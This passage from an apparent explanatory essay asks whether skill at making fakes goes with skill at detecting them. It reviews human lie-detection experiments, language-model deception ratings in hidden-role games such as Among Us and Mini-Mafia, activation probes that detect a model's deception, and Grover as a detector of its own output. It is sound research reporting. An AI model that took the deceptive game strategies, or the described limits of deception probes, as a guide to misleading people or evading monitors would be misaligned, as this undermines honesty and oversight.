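The example also shows how a test of detection skill can mislead. A producer may recognise its own work only because it has the equivalent of a seed, so a fair test has to include fakes that somebody else made. A copy of a language model is an intermediate case. It has the same program as the original, but it has the random choices and the conversation that led to a particular text only if somebody supplies them.

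### How far these results reach

These theorems don't show that good producers usually make bad judges. Kearns et al. and Naor each constructed sources with a particular property, which is enough to refute a universal rule but doesn't show how often the rule fails in practice. The opponent in Gold's game is also much more hostile than most real data. Karbasi et al. say that their results also hold for examples that arrive at random, so the opponent doesn't fully explain the difficulty of judging. But their results require a verdict that is eventually right about everything the model could produce, and a real detector can be useful even if it misses a fifth of the fakes.

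"Eventually" can also mean a very long time. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit* (the same main title as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's paper), studied how many examples a learner needs before it can reliably produce valid strings. For context-free languages, a standard class that includes the syntax of many programming languages, they proved that no program can compute a sufficient number in general, even when there are only two candidate languages. So although producing valid strings is always possible eventually, it isn't necessarily practical. The positive result about labelled fakes is also limited, because it assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a label, while real detectors constantly have to judge kinds of fakes that nobody has labelled.

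The most important difference is that language models assign explicit probabilities to text. They can therefore both generate and evaluate it, so the problem with the lamps doesn't arise for them in its basic form. As Tewari explains, generative adversarial networks, best known for making images, give no probabilities, and computing them for the diffusion models behind many newer image generators is usually impractical.

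But even a language model gives the probability of a text only in a particular context. Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a judge may see only the answer. To compute how probable that answer was, the judge would have to add up its probability over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it. The hidden reasoning corresponds to the hidden coins. The judge can estimate the total by sampling some chains. This estimate may be good enough for a short answer that the model often gives, but it is much less reliable for a long program that the model would write in exactly that form only once.

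## Do people who lie well detect lies well?

The theorems show that skill at producing and skill at judging can differ in principle, but people may still use the same knowledge for both. Lying is a convenient test because researchers can have the same person tell lies and judge other people's. If the first premise of the argument for "yes" holds for people, good liars should tend to be good at catching lies.

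Most people are bad at detecting lies. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combines results from 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment or training. On average they were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of truths but only 47 percent of lies, a d′ of about 0.2. This average is stable. *The Number of Senders and Total Judgments Matter More Than Sample Size* (Levine, Daiku and Masip, 2021) reports that results far from 54 percent come almost entirely from small experiments, and that raising the stakes or using expert judges makes little difference. Researchers testing whether good liars are also good lie detectors are therefore looking for differences in a skill that most people barely have.

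### A game of lying and judging

*You can't kid a kidder* used a competitive game. Wright and colleagues put 51 adults into ten groups of five or six strangers and asked them whether they agreed with ten opinions, such as that smoking should be banned in all public places. The answers established each player's real opinions. On each turn, one player turned over a card with a topic and an instruction to lie or be honest. The player then argued for their real or pretended opinion for about 20 seconds, and the others marked whether they thought the player was lying. Every player both spoke and judged, speaking 10 or 20 times and lying half the time. The most credible speaker and the most accurate judge each won £50.

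Judges were right 54.1 percent of the time, almost exactly the usual figure. They were more suspicious than most judges, perhaps because they knew they were in a contest. They caught 57.1 percent of lies but recognised only 51.1 percent of truths.

Every player received two d′ scores, one as a judge, where higher is better, and one as a liar, where *lower* is better. For example, if Asha's lies look just like her truths, she scores 0 as a liar, and she might score 0.6 as a judge. Tom, whose lies are obvious, might score 0.8 as a liar and 0.1 as a judge. Asha is better at both, but her liar score is lower than Tom's and her judge score is higher. A negative correlation between the scores therefore means that better liars tend to be better judges, and Wright and colleagues found a correlation of −0.348.

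This link is modest. Differences in one skill account for about 12 percent of the differences in the other. Judges' accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, so a player one standard deviation better than average at lying would be expected to judge correctly about 57 percent of the time instead of 54.

The liar score also measures only how well listeners can tell a player's lies from the same player's truths, which is narrower than what most people mean by a good liar. If listeners disbelieve 30 percent of a player's lies and 30 percent of their truths, the d′ is 0. It is also 0 if they disbelieve 70 percent of each, though only the first player would do well as a confidence trickster. Wright and colleagues measured general credibility separately and found no significant link between it and skill at detecting lies.

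### The repeat

The same laboratory ran the game again with 75 new players in groups of five, this time using tablet computers. *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) found a stronger correlation.

| | 2012 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 51 | 75 |
| Judges' accuracy | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| Judges' average d′ | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Correlation between the two d′ scores | −0.348 | −0.471 |
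| Average delay before a lie | 6.5 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| Average delay before a truth | 4.6 seconds | 4.1 seconds |

The judges' average accuracy in 2015 was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. That doesn't rule out a real correlation, because some players could be reliably right while others are reliably wrong. Each player judged 64 statements, so if everyone had guessed, their accuracy would have had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The actual figure was 9.4, which gives some support to this possibility. But some of the extra spread could come from how players were grouped, since a player grouped with bad liars has an easier job.

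### How strong is the evidence?

Two positive results are stronger evidence than one, but both came from the same laboratory and used the same procedure. They also share a statistical problem, because players judged only members of their own group, so their scores aren't independent.

Suppose, for example, that all judges are equally skilled and that every group of five contains exactly one transparent liar. The other four players score well as judges because they can judge this person's statements. The transparent liar scores badly because the other four are all unreadable. The correlation between how well players detect lies and how easily their own lies are detected would then be −1, despite their equal skill as judges. Differences between groups make the correlation more positive, because players in a group with several transparent liars tend to score high on both measures. With random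 assignment the two effects cancel on average, but in an experiment with only ten groups, chance could still produce a sizeable correlation.

The usual significance test ignores this problem. For the 2012 experiment, it gave a p-value of 0.006, meaning that a correlation this strong would arise by chance only 6 times in 1,000 if the skills were unrelated. That figure appears to come from a one-tailed test, which counts only correlations in the predicted direction; counting both directions gives about 0.012. In the simplified case above, every pair of players counts twice, because each player's transparency affects the other's score as a judge. Correcting for this is roughly like halving the number of players, which raises the 2012 p-value to about 0.08. The 2015 p-value would stay below 0.01, so that experiment is stronger evidence than the 2012 one, which is only suggestive on its own.

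### What other researchers found

Two studies, from 1979 and 1986, found no link between lying well and detecting lies well, although Wright and colleagues note that the correlation in the 1986 study approached statistical significance. They suggest that the skill may work best when people interact, whereas participants in those studies didn't meet face to face. This is possible, but their own game allowed only limited interaction. As they describe it, judges listen to a short speech and then record a verdict without asking any questions.

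In 2013 the group wrote that other laboratories had not yet examined its finding. Researchers elsewhere have since run a round-robin experiment, in which everyone lies to and judges everyone else. Their data did not fit a general ability for deception. Participants varied more as liars than as judges, and one appeared to be an unusually transparent liar.

A link between lying well and detecting lies may be hard to find because people differ so little in how well they detect lies. In the largest data set of this kind, analysed by Levine and colleagues, 50 people each answered eight questions about themselves, on topics such as their favourite holiday destination, and lied in about half of their answers. Everyone judged everyone else, which produced 19,348 usable judgments. Judges' accuracy averaged 55 percent, with a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points. Each judge made about 387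 judgments, so luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and skill at lying could explain little of the remaining variation.

Liars varied more, with a standard deviation of 8 points in how often others judged them correctly. Levine argues on his website that average accuracy is slightly above chance because a small share of people are very bad liars who usually give themselves away. If judges were always right about 8 percent of people and guessed about the rest, they would be right 54 percent of the time. On this view, the 54 percent average reflects a few bad liars more than anyone's ability to detect lies.

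Even the differences between liars may not be stable. A person who answers eight questions could look transparent because of one or two awkward answers. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* used several messages from each speaker, and more than 45,000 judgments, to separate the effect of the speaker from that of the message. The results did not support the claim that accuracy at detecting lies depends on who is speaking. If that is right, lying well may not be much of a lasting trait, at least among speakers as similar as these. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, all of them were young adults and many were psychology students, so they may have differed little in the social skills that make someone credible.

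On balance, this evidence is against a strong general link between lying well and detecting lies well. A weaker link that appears mainly when people lie face to face is still possible, and would fit the two experiments that found a link.

### People who bullshit often

Frequent deception is easier to study than skilful deception, because researchers can ask people how often they deceive. Littrell, Risko and Fugelsang (2021), in *You can't bullshit a bullshitter (or can you?)*, did this for bullshitting in three studies with 826 participants. They distinguished persuasive bullshitting, meant to impress or persuade, from evasive bullshitting, meant to avoid a straight answer.

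People who often engaged in persuasive bullshitting were *more* likely to fall for misleading information, even when the researchers took cognitive ability and analytical thinking into account. One explanation, in the University of Waterloo's *Research shows that people who BS are more likely to fall for BS*, is that these people assume something is deep or accurate if it sounds that way to them. Evasive bullshitters were much better at telling superficial profundity from the real thing.

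This counts against the idea that producing a lot of misleading material automatically teaches people to recognise it. Unlike a liar, a persuasive bullshitter may not start with an accurate idea of the truth and then depart from it. Someone who can't tell a profound sentence from an empty one can still produce many empty ones without learning anything that would help to detect them.

The study doesn't contradict the lying game's results, however. Emma Young pointed out in an article for the British Psychological Society that the researchers measured how often people bullshitted, not how well they did it. They also tested whether people were taken in by misleading information, which isn't the same as judging whether a speaker is sincere, since a person can sincerely repeat nonsense.

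### Shared reasoning, practice or feedback

If the correlation in the lying game is real, it could have several causes. Whether teaching someone to lie would make them better at detecting lies depends on the cause.

One possible cause of a link between the two skills is that both involve reasoning about other people's minds. A liar has to work out what the listener believes, and the listener has to work out what the speaker is hiding. *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever*, a paper on people's ability to fake, gives the example of a liar who sees doubt in the other person's face and adjusts the story. The paper predicted that people who are good at recognising emotions would also be better at faking.

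The delays in the lying game show how such knowledge could help with both lying and detecting lies. Players took longer to start speaking before a lie than before a truth. Those with a smaller difference between the two delays tended to be harder to catch, although this link was weak in both experiments and not quite statistically significant in the 2012 one. A player who knows that hesitation gives liars away can answer promptly when lying and listen for hesitation in others. But neither experiment tested whether the best judges relied on this cue or whether the best liars controlled it on purpose.

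Questionnaires gave the shared-reasoning explanation little support. In the 2012 experiment, neither skill was correlated with self-reported empathy or with how well people said they could identify their own emotions, but people may not know how good they are at reading others. Neither skill was related to IQ, but this is also weak evidence because only 31 players took the IQ test. With so few people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant, so a link with IQ as strong as the experiment's main result could easily have been missed.

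Practice is another possible explanation. Wright, Berry and Bird (2013), in *Deceptively simple*, suggested that people may build an implicit model of how deception works from everyday experience, and use it both to control their own behaviour and to assess other people's. In the 2015 experiment, people who found lying more acceptable were better liars (a correlation of −0.245 with their liar score). The researchers thought these people might lie more often and so get more practice.

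But people who found lying acceptable were no better at *detecting* lies; the correlation with their judge score was −0.022. If practice at lying improved detection, they should have scored somewhat higher, although an experiment with 75 people could miss an effect as small as the one expected. Wright and colleagues also describe a 1981 study in which highly manipulative people lied better than others but were no better at spotting lies. That result would fit practice improving only lying, not detection, but later studies have mostly failed to confirm that manipulative people are better liars.

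People who lie a lot may also live among people who lie a lot, which may give them more practice at judging lies as well as telling them. To learn from that practice, they have to find out when they judged wrongly, and in ordinary life people rarely do, because a successful lie stays hidden. Bond and DePaulo summarise the psychologist Paul Ekman's view that this lack of feedback is one reason people are so bad at detecting lies.

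Feedback could therefore make criminals good at detecting lies even if their own lying plays no part. A drug dealer who believes the wrong person may lose money or be arrested, and will usually find out why. A police officer may hear more lies but never learn which statements were false. If prisoners judged lies better than police officers did, that would support learning from mistakes at least as much as learning from lying. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need honest people who often discover that others have deceived them, and liars who seldom do.

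Poker gives much better feedback than conversation. Scientific American's *Liars*, an article about the 2012 experiment, opens with the last hand of the 2011 World Series of Poker, in which Pius Heinz called a bluff by Martin Staszko and won $8.7 million. A player who calls a bluff sees the other player's cards right away. Good poker players could learn to detect bluffs by getting this feedback thousands of times, even if they rarely bluff themselves.

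Sport makes it easier to separate the effect of producing fakes from the effect of watching them. In handball, attackers both make and face feints, whereas goalkeepers face them constantly but seldom fake a shot. Both find out almost at once whether they were fooled. If attackers recognized faked shots better than equally experienced goalkeepers, that would suggest that making the movement oneself improves detection. If the two groups did equally well, watching with feedback would be enough.

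Doing something, and not only watching it, may help people perceive it. Wright and colleagues cite research in which carrying out a movement improved people's perception of the same movement in others, which would be transfer from production to perception. But a movement such as a throw uses the same joints and muscles whoever makes it, and the motion is visible. Two people can lie about nuclear power in completely different ways, so practising one lie may reveal little about the other.

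The 1986 study came closest to testing whether practice at lying improves lie detection, because it varied the order of the roles. Some participants gave honest and dishonest descriptions of other people before judging such descriptions, and the rest judged first. Those who spoke first judged more accurately. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between the two skills, because the researchers controlled who spoke first. But the speakers had also given honest descriptions and become familiar with the task. Testing whether the lying itself helped would require a comparison group that gave only honest descriptions before judging.

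## Do language models that deceive well detect deception well?

Testing language models avoids some of the problems with the experiments on people, because one model can play both liar and judge in thousands of games, with no memory of earlier games. Researchers mostly use hidden-role games, in which a few players secretly belong to a hostile team and the majority tries to identify them. If making and spotting fakes require the same knowledge, models that do well in the secret role should also tend to do well in the majority.

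### Two ratings for each model

In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had 18 language models play 2,054 games of a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates do small tasks around a spaceship while two impostors try to kill them without witnesses. When a player reports a body or calls a meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. Crewmates win if they eject both impostors or finish all their tasks. Impostors win if they kill enough crewmates or if 50 steps pass. The models received only the rules, with no examples of how to lie.

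Each model got a deception rating from its games as an impostor and a detection rating from its games as a crewmate. Both used Elo, the system that ranks chess players, and started at 1500. The gap between two ratings predicts who will win. For an impostor with rating R_i facing crewmates with an average rating of R_c, the predicted chance of winning is

$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_c-R_i)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give the impostor a predicted 50 percent chance of winning, a lead of 200 points gives 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 percent. After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E_i), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E_i is the predicted chance of winning. An impostor with an even chance gains 16 points by winning, while one with a 91 percent chance gains about 3. Over many games, the ratings settle where predicted win rates match actual ones.

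Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest deception ratings. Their developers had trained them using reinforcement learning on tasks, in which a model tries many answers and gets rewarded for the ones that succeed. But these models were no better at detection than smaller models without that training. Newer models also had higher deception ratings than older ones, but detection ratings showed no such trend. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that AI progress was improving deception but not detection. *WOLF* (2025), a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, took a similar idea as its guiding hypothesis.

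### How the rules affect the ratings

If training makes models much better at deceiving and no better at detecting, the two skills can't share much knowledge. But the game's rules could produce part of this pattern.

An impostor team has two players and a crew has five, so one strong player helps the impostors more. Suppose a team's strength is the average of its players' strengths, and one model is 200 points stronger than all the others in both roles. It adds 100 points to an impostor team but only 40 to a crew, which raises its chance of winning from 50 percent to 64 percent as an impostor and 56 percent as a crewmate. Its deception rating would therefore settle about 100 points above average and its detection rating about 40 points above, even though it is equally good at both.

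This affects how to read the main comparison. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso drew a line through the average ratings, with detection rising one point for each point of deception. Most reasoning models were on the deception side of the line, but any model that had improved equally at both skills would be there too.

The lack of a trend in detection is harder to attribute to luck. Each of the 18 models played as a crewmate about 570 times, so luck would typically change its win rate by about two percentage points. An improvement of six points should have been visible.

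The ratings also depend on more than deceiving and detecting. A crew can win by finishing its tasks without identifying anyone. An impostor that plans its route well and kills only when alone with its victim may hardly need to lie. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) analysed 1,100 games of Among Us between AI agents and found that impostors mostly equivocated instead of telling outright lies, and that deception rarely improved their win rates. Better planning may therefore explain some of the reasoning models' high "deception" ratings.

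### Games that depend more on judgement

*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) introduces Mini-Mafia, a game that has no tasks and gives one player's judgement much more weight. It starts with a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. The mafioso kills a villager, and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and then vote on whom to arrest. The remaining villager usually has to decide whether to believe the detective or the mafioso.

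Costa and Vicente found that a simple formula predicts the mafioso's chance of winning, p, quite well:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = v \times (m-d)$$

Here m is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, d is the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v is the villager's skill at detecting. If v is 0, the mafioso wins half of games, whatever the values of m and d. If d is one unit higher than m, the mafioso wins 27 percent of games when v is 1 and 12 percent when v is 2.

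Ten models each played 500 games as the mafioso and 500 as the villager against the same sets of opponents. Adding up the published win counts gives these results:

| Model | Won as mafioso | Won as villager |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% |
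| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.63, so better deceivers tended to be better detectors. But general ability alone could produce a correlation of that size. With only ten models, the figure is also compatible with a true correlation from about 0 to 0.9. The ranking of deceivers also depends on the prompt. When Costa and Vicente cut the instructions to a dozen words, the new deception scores correlated with the old ones at only about 0.5.

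The models differed more as villagers (a range of 29 percentage points) than as mafiosos (20 points). This suggests that the detection ratings in Among Us may be similar partly because one crewmate can do little to affect the result.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the clearest exception to the correlation. It was the third-best deceiver but the worst detector, and as a villager it voted correctly only 50.6 percent of the time. In one game, the detective announced at once that she had investigated Bob and found he was the mafioso. Sonnet called this a bold claim, noticed that Bob sounded defensive, and wrote that it was leaning towards believing the detective, but it voted to arrest her.

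*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) avoided the problem of unequal team sizes differently, by having one model fill every seat on a team. It rated ten models on both sides of six hidden-role games and found that some models were better at deceiving and others at detecting, even within the same game. In Resistance, where hidden spies try to join teams and sabotage their missions, GPT-5-mini had the highest rating against the spies (1296) but was only average as a spy (1076). Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, was also average as a spy (1050) but had the lowest rating against the spies (603).

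Detection may not be a single skill. As villagers in Werewolf, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast about three quarters of their daytime votes against werewolves, compared with 43 percent for random voting. Yet nine of the ten models each had at least one game, out of six, in which they were not reliably better than chance at identifying opponents.

He and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini practice by playing ten games of Werewolf against itself, reading transcripts that revealed every player's hidden moves, and writing itself a strategy guide. With the guide, its win rate rose from 37 to 67 percent as the werewolves and from 63 to 72 percent as the villagers. The villagers' gain is small enough to be luck, since each figure comes from 60 games. The same experience seems to have helped the deceivers more. But the transcripts covered both roles, so the experiment can't show how practicing only deception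 would affect detection.

### Has the gap closed in newer models?

There is less evidence about the strongest recent models, partly because some leaderboards give each model one rating that combines deceiving and detecting. The Werewolf leaderboard in Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (January 2026) is one example.

*Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes an earlier Werewolf tournament that rated seven models separately in each role. GPT-5 won 96.7 percent of its games, according to The Decoder. If it played both roles equally often, it must have won at least 93 percent of its games in each, so the best model at deceiving also played extremely well as a villager.

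On the hobby leaderboard Clocktower Radio, several models from 2026 play a complex hidden-role game as either the Good or the Evil team. The top six models all win more often as Good, the team that has to find the liars. GPT-5.5 wins 73 percent of games as Good and 54 percent as Evil, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wins 82 and 55 percent. This looks like the opposite of the gap in Among Us, but the rules may simply favour Good.

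Comparing models with one another avoids that problem. MiMo-V2.5-Pro wins 88 percent of its matches as Good, the highest rate of the six models, but only 58 percent as Evil. Kimi K2.6 wins 76 percent as Good and 74 percent as Evil. MiMo's figures come from 26 matches and Kimi's from 34, so luck could easily shift any of these rates by about eight points.

Overall, the games don't show that models are consistently better at deceiving than at detecting. They also don't show that the best deceivers are reliably the best detectors, after accounting for differences in general ability.

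### Sounding truthful without knowing how lies sound

A model could win as a deceiver without knowing what gives liars away. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, tested that knowledge more directly. They trained a classifier that distinguished true personal stories from invented ones with 78 percent accuracy, then chose stories it had classified correctly with high confidence. People and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrote these stories to reverse the classification without changing the meaning. Both the people and the model had up to ten attempts per story and saw the classification and confidence after each one.

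Llama made 90.6 percent of the lies pass as truths but only 4.2 percent of the truths pass as lies. The figures for people were 52.7 percent and 52.2 percent.

Someone who knows how lies differ from truths should be able to make a story seem either more true or more false. When people wanted a story to seem true, they used fewer words about thinking and more sensory detail relative to those words. When they wanted it to seem false, they did the opposite. Llama added sensory detail and used fewer words about thinking whether the story was meant to seem true or false. It seems to have been able to make a story sound truthful without having a usable model of what lies look like.

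Another possibility is that Llama ignored the goal and its ordinary style happens to sound truthful. To check, Pfründer and colleagues asked it to paraphrase the stories without mentioning deception. After this, 35.4 percent of the lies passed, compared with 53.8 percent on the first attempt when Llama was asked to disguise them. So the instruction to disguise the lies helped, but much of Llama's success came from rewriting alone. A model can succeed this way without being able to identify which features make a lie suspicious, an ability that detection requires.

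The 90.6 percent figure also overstates the classifier's failure. Llama's rewrites shifted nearly every story's score towards "truthful", but the classifier still tended to score lies as more suspect than truths. Its AUC was 0.77 after Llama's rewrites, compared with 0.86 before any attack and 0.59 after people's rewrites. With a lower threshold, the classifier could have caught more of Llama's lies, but it would also have flagged more honest stories.

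Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training models to be honest may leave them without a good representation of deceptive language. If so, a model trained differently might do better. They used only one classifier in the main experiment, and people may have succeeded partly by finding its particular weaknesses. Most importantly, they did not measure how well Llama itself detects lies, so their results leave open whether a model that can't imitate a lie might still recognise one.

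### Earlier evidence of a gap between producing and judging

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed a general reason why models might produce things they can't judge. A person usually has to understand a subject before producing expert work in it, but a language model learns directly from examples of such work and may not need the same understanding.

To test this, the researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people write answers to tasks from 13 language datasets and also choose the right answer from several candidates. On 10 of the 13, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them. The two skills were also more closely linked in people than in GPT-4.

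The gap was largest when the wrong answers were hard to spot. GPT-4 always chose the right summary of an article when the alternatives were about something else, but only 19 percent of the time when they were subtly wrong. Good deceptive artifacts are also subtly wrong, so this result is more relevant to detection than the average. But these models are several generations old, and the tasks did not involve deception.

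Heitkoetter, Gerovitch and Newhouse (2024) came closer to testing this question in *An Assessment of Model-on-Model Deception*. They had GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2 write more than 10,000 explanations defending wrong verdicts on exam answers. The same models then judged the answers with and without these explanations. With the explanations, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from nearly 70 percent to about 20 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. More capable models were only slightly better at resisting the deception.

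More capable models were not better at misleading others either. GPT-3.5 was the least effective deceiver, partly because it failed to defend the wrong verdict in 15.8 percent of its sampled explanations, compared with about 5 percent for the Llama models. Removing such explanations narrowed the gap in effectiveness.

The prompt used for wrong answers may explain why producing these explanations taught so little about detecting them. It told the model that the answer had already been proven correct and didn't need checking, so a model could write a misleading explanation without knowing what was wrong with it. The judging models, however, often had the relevant knowledge, since they had given the right verdict before reading the explanation, but they abandoned it afterward.

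### Is the information there to use?

Detection could also lag because a written lie may contain no sign of deception. In *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) asked people to argue for statements and counted an argument as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement. The verbal signs that earlier research had linked to lying barely correlated with these labels. Language models, including larger ones, performed close to chance and called most of the arguments honest.

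In such cases, a writer can deceive by making a good argument, and knowing how to do that gives a judge no signs of deception to look for. The result also raises a doubt about classifiers like the one Pfründer and colleagues used. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that much earlier success at detecting deception comes from peculiarities of particular datasets.

A judge has much more evidence when it has access to the liar's internal workings. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of these numbers, on examples of honest and dishonest text from outside the game. On Among Us, one of these probes reached an AUC of 0.94 for false statements and 0.99 for deception, which includes true statements and actions meant to mislead. For deception, the AUC stayed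 above 0.95 even without the model's written reasoning.

This suggests that a model may contain information about the deception that it doesn't use to detect deception by others. But unlike crewmates, the probes read activations from the deceiver's own turn, including its private instructions. Those instructions include the fact that the player is an impostor, and the researchers acknowledge that the probes might partly detect the role instead of the deception.

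A player's role also doesn't reliably show whether a particular statement is false, as *Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) points out about Werewolf. *Telling FIBS* (2026) therefore labels statements from Among Us by both the player's role and whether the statement is false given what the player knows. Crewmates rarely lie, so the researchers had to create 1,616 examples by replaying situations and instructing the model to make a specific false claim.

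Probes also seem to detect an intention to mislead better than they detect falsehood. Probes trained on deliberate dishonesty did not work on TruthfulQA, a set of questions with true and false answers, when nobody had told the model to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think this is because the model was still trying to answer truthfully. They found that when it had to continue from a false answer, it often returned towards the truth.

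## Using a generator to detect its own output

The probes in the Among Us experiment read the lying model's activations while it was lying. An engineer who has only the finished text can still use the model's internals by running the text back through the model that may have written it. The detector and the forger then have the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it writes. If skill at making fakes ever helps a model detect them, it should help in this case.

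### Grover against Grover

Zellers and colleagues trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of news to write articles that fit a given headline, date and outlet. They built it in three sizes, with 124 million, 355 million and 1.5 billion weights. When the largest version rewrote articles from propaganda sites, readers' average rating of their trustworthiness rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3.

The researchers turned Grover into a detector by adding a marker at the end of each article and training the model to output "human" or "machine" from its activations at that point. They trained it on 5,000 articles of each kind. The detector started from a copy of Grover saved seven eighths of the way through its original training, while the finished version generated the machine-written articles, so the two had similar but not identical weights.

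Two other language models were trained on the same examples. GPT-2, from OpenAI, has the same design as Grover but had previously learned from web pages of all kinds. BERT, from Google, reads text in both directions and is mostly used to classify text rather than write it. The table shows the percentage of articles each detector classified correctly; guessing would score 50.

| Detector | Fakes by 1.5B Grover | Fakes by 355M Grover | Fakes by 124M Grover |
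|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, 1.5B | 91.6 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Grover, 355M | 79.5 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 70.1 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| BERT, large | 68.0 | 78.9 | 93.7 |
| Grover, 124M | 71.3 | 79.4 | 90.0 |
| GPT-2, 124M | 67.7 | 73.2 | 81.8 |
| BERT, base | 67.2 | 75.0 | 82.0 |

The best-known comparison is 92 percent for Grover against 73 percent for the best alternative, though the detailed results put the best alternative at 70.1 percent on the largest generator. The 92 percent (91.6 before rounding) comes from the largest Grover, and no rival of that size was tested. Among detectors with about 355 million weights, Grover scored 79.5 percent, GPT-2 70.1 percent and BERT 68.0 percent. Grover's lead over GPT-2 therefore falls from 21.5 points to 9.4 when the two are the same size.

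The other 12 points could come from the detector's size or from its similarity to the generator, which is nearly the same model. Results for the smaller generators help separate these explanations. The 355M Grover classified 91.0 percent of articles correctly when tested on its own output, but the 1.5B Grover reached 98.7 percent on the same articles. On the smallest Grover's articles, even BERT-large (93.7 percent) did better than the model that generated them (90.0 percent). A bigger detector can thus beat one that has the generator's own weights, even if the bigger one is an unrelated model rarely used to generate text.

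Training on news is another confound. Grover predicted news text much better than GPT-2 models of the same size, so it may have been better at detecting fake news regardless of what wrote it. To allow for this, Zellers and colleagues gave BERT extra training on news, but it still detected fakes less accurately than Grover at equal size. However, BERT also has a different design from Grover. GPT-2 shares Grover's design but lacked its news training, so neither model differed from Grover in only one respect.

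The generator's weights were also not enough by themselves to detect its output. When the training set contained only 16 to 256 of the largest Grover's articles, accuracy stayed around 50 percent. It rose to about 78 percent when the researchers filled out the set with fake articles from the 355M version.

### The missing tail

Zellers and colleagues attribute the benefit of sharing the generator's weights to how language models pick words. A language model learns to continue text written by people, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text. An odd word makes the next one harder to choose well, and the text gradually drifts away from anything a person would write. Grover assigned lower probability, on average, to the words in its own freely sampled articles than to those in human ones, and the difference grew with length.

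To prevent this drift, programmers usually stop the model from picking very unlikely words. In *nucleus sampling*, the program ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps those at the top of the list until their probabilities add up to a cut-off such as 0.96, and discards the rest. Suppose that after "The parcel arrived" a model gives "late" a probability of 0.60, "yesterday" 0.30 and "damaged" 0.06, with the last 0.04 spread over thousands of other words. With a cut-off of 0.96, the program picks only from the first three.

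People do sometimes write "purple". If the model's probabilities describe human writing well, a person picks a word from the discarded tail about 4 percent of the time. Treating each word as one token, the chance that a person writes 100 words without ever using the tail is

$$0.96^{100} \approx 0.017$$

or about 1.7 percent. For 500 words it is about one in 700 million. A judge who has the generator's probabilities and knows the cut-off can therefore check whether any word falls outside the allowed set. If one does, the generator didn't write the passage with that setting. If none of the 100 words does, the passage is about 59 times as likely to come from the generator as from a person. This is the comparison of two likelihoods that a judge needs, and the cut-off makes it possible by ruling out most human text.

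A judge with a different model would allow a slightly different set of words. It might find that 3 words in 100 fall outside that set when the text is fake, and 5 in 100 when a person wrote it. These counts overlap too much to classify most short passages.

Grover's detector learned from examples and may not have counted words in this way, but some evidence fits the explanation. Detection was hardest with a cut-off between about 0.94 and 0.98. The text drifted more with a higher cut-off, and the missing tail was more obvious with a lower one. The hardest cut-off was also considerably lower for BERT-large than for a Grover of the same size, as expected if BERT could not locate the start of the tail precisely.

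If this explanation is right, Grover's advantage has little to do with its skill at writing fakes. A poor language model with the same cut-off would leave the same kind of gap in its text, and the gap would be detectable using that model's own weights. The self-detection results support this. From smallest to largest, the Grover models correctly classified 90.0, 91.0 and 91.6 percent of articles when the fakes were their own, although the largest model's fakes were much harder for every other detector to identify. Bigger Grovers were better at both writing and detecting fakes, and the two improvements roughly cancelled out when they judged their own work.

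### A better detector that doesn't write

OpenAI tested the same idea on GPT-2 in the same year and reached a different conclusion. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) trained detectors from RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT that learns by filling in hidden words and isn't designed to write. The larger RoBERTa, with only 356 million weights, identified text from the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 with about 95 percent accuracy. RoBERTa also consistently beat a GPT-2 of equal size trained as a detector in the same way.

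Solaiman and colleagues suggest this is because a detector can use the words on both sides of each word, whereas a generator like GPT-2 uses only the words before it. That restriction suits writing, because the rest of the text doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't help a detector, which has the whole text.

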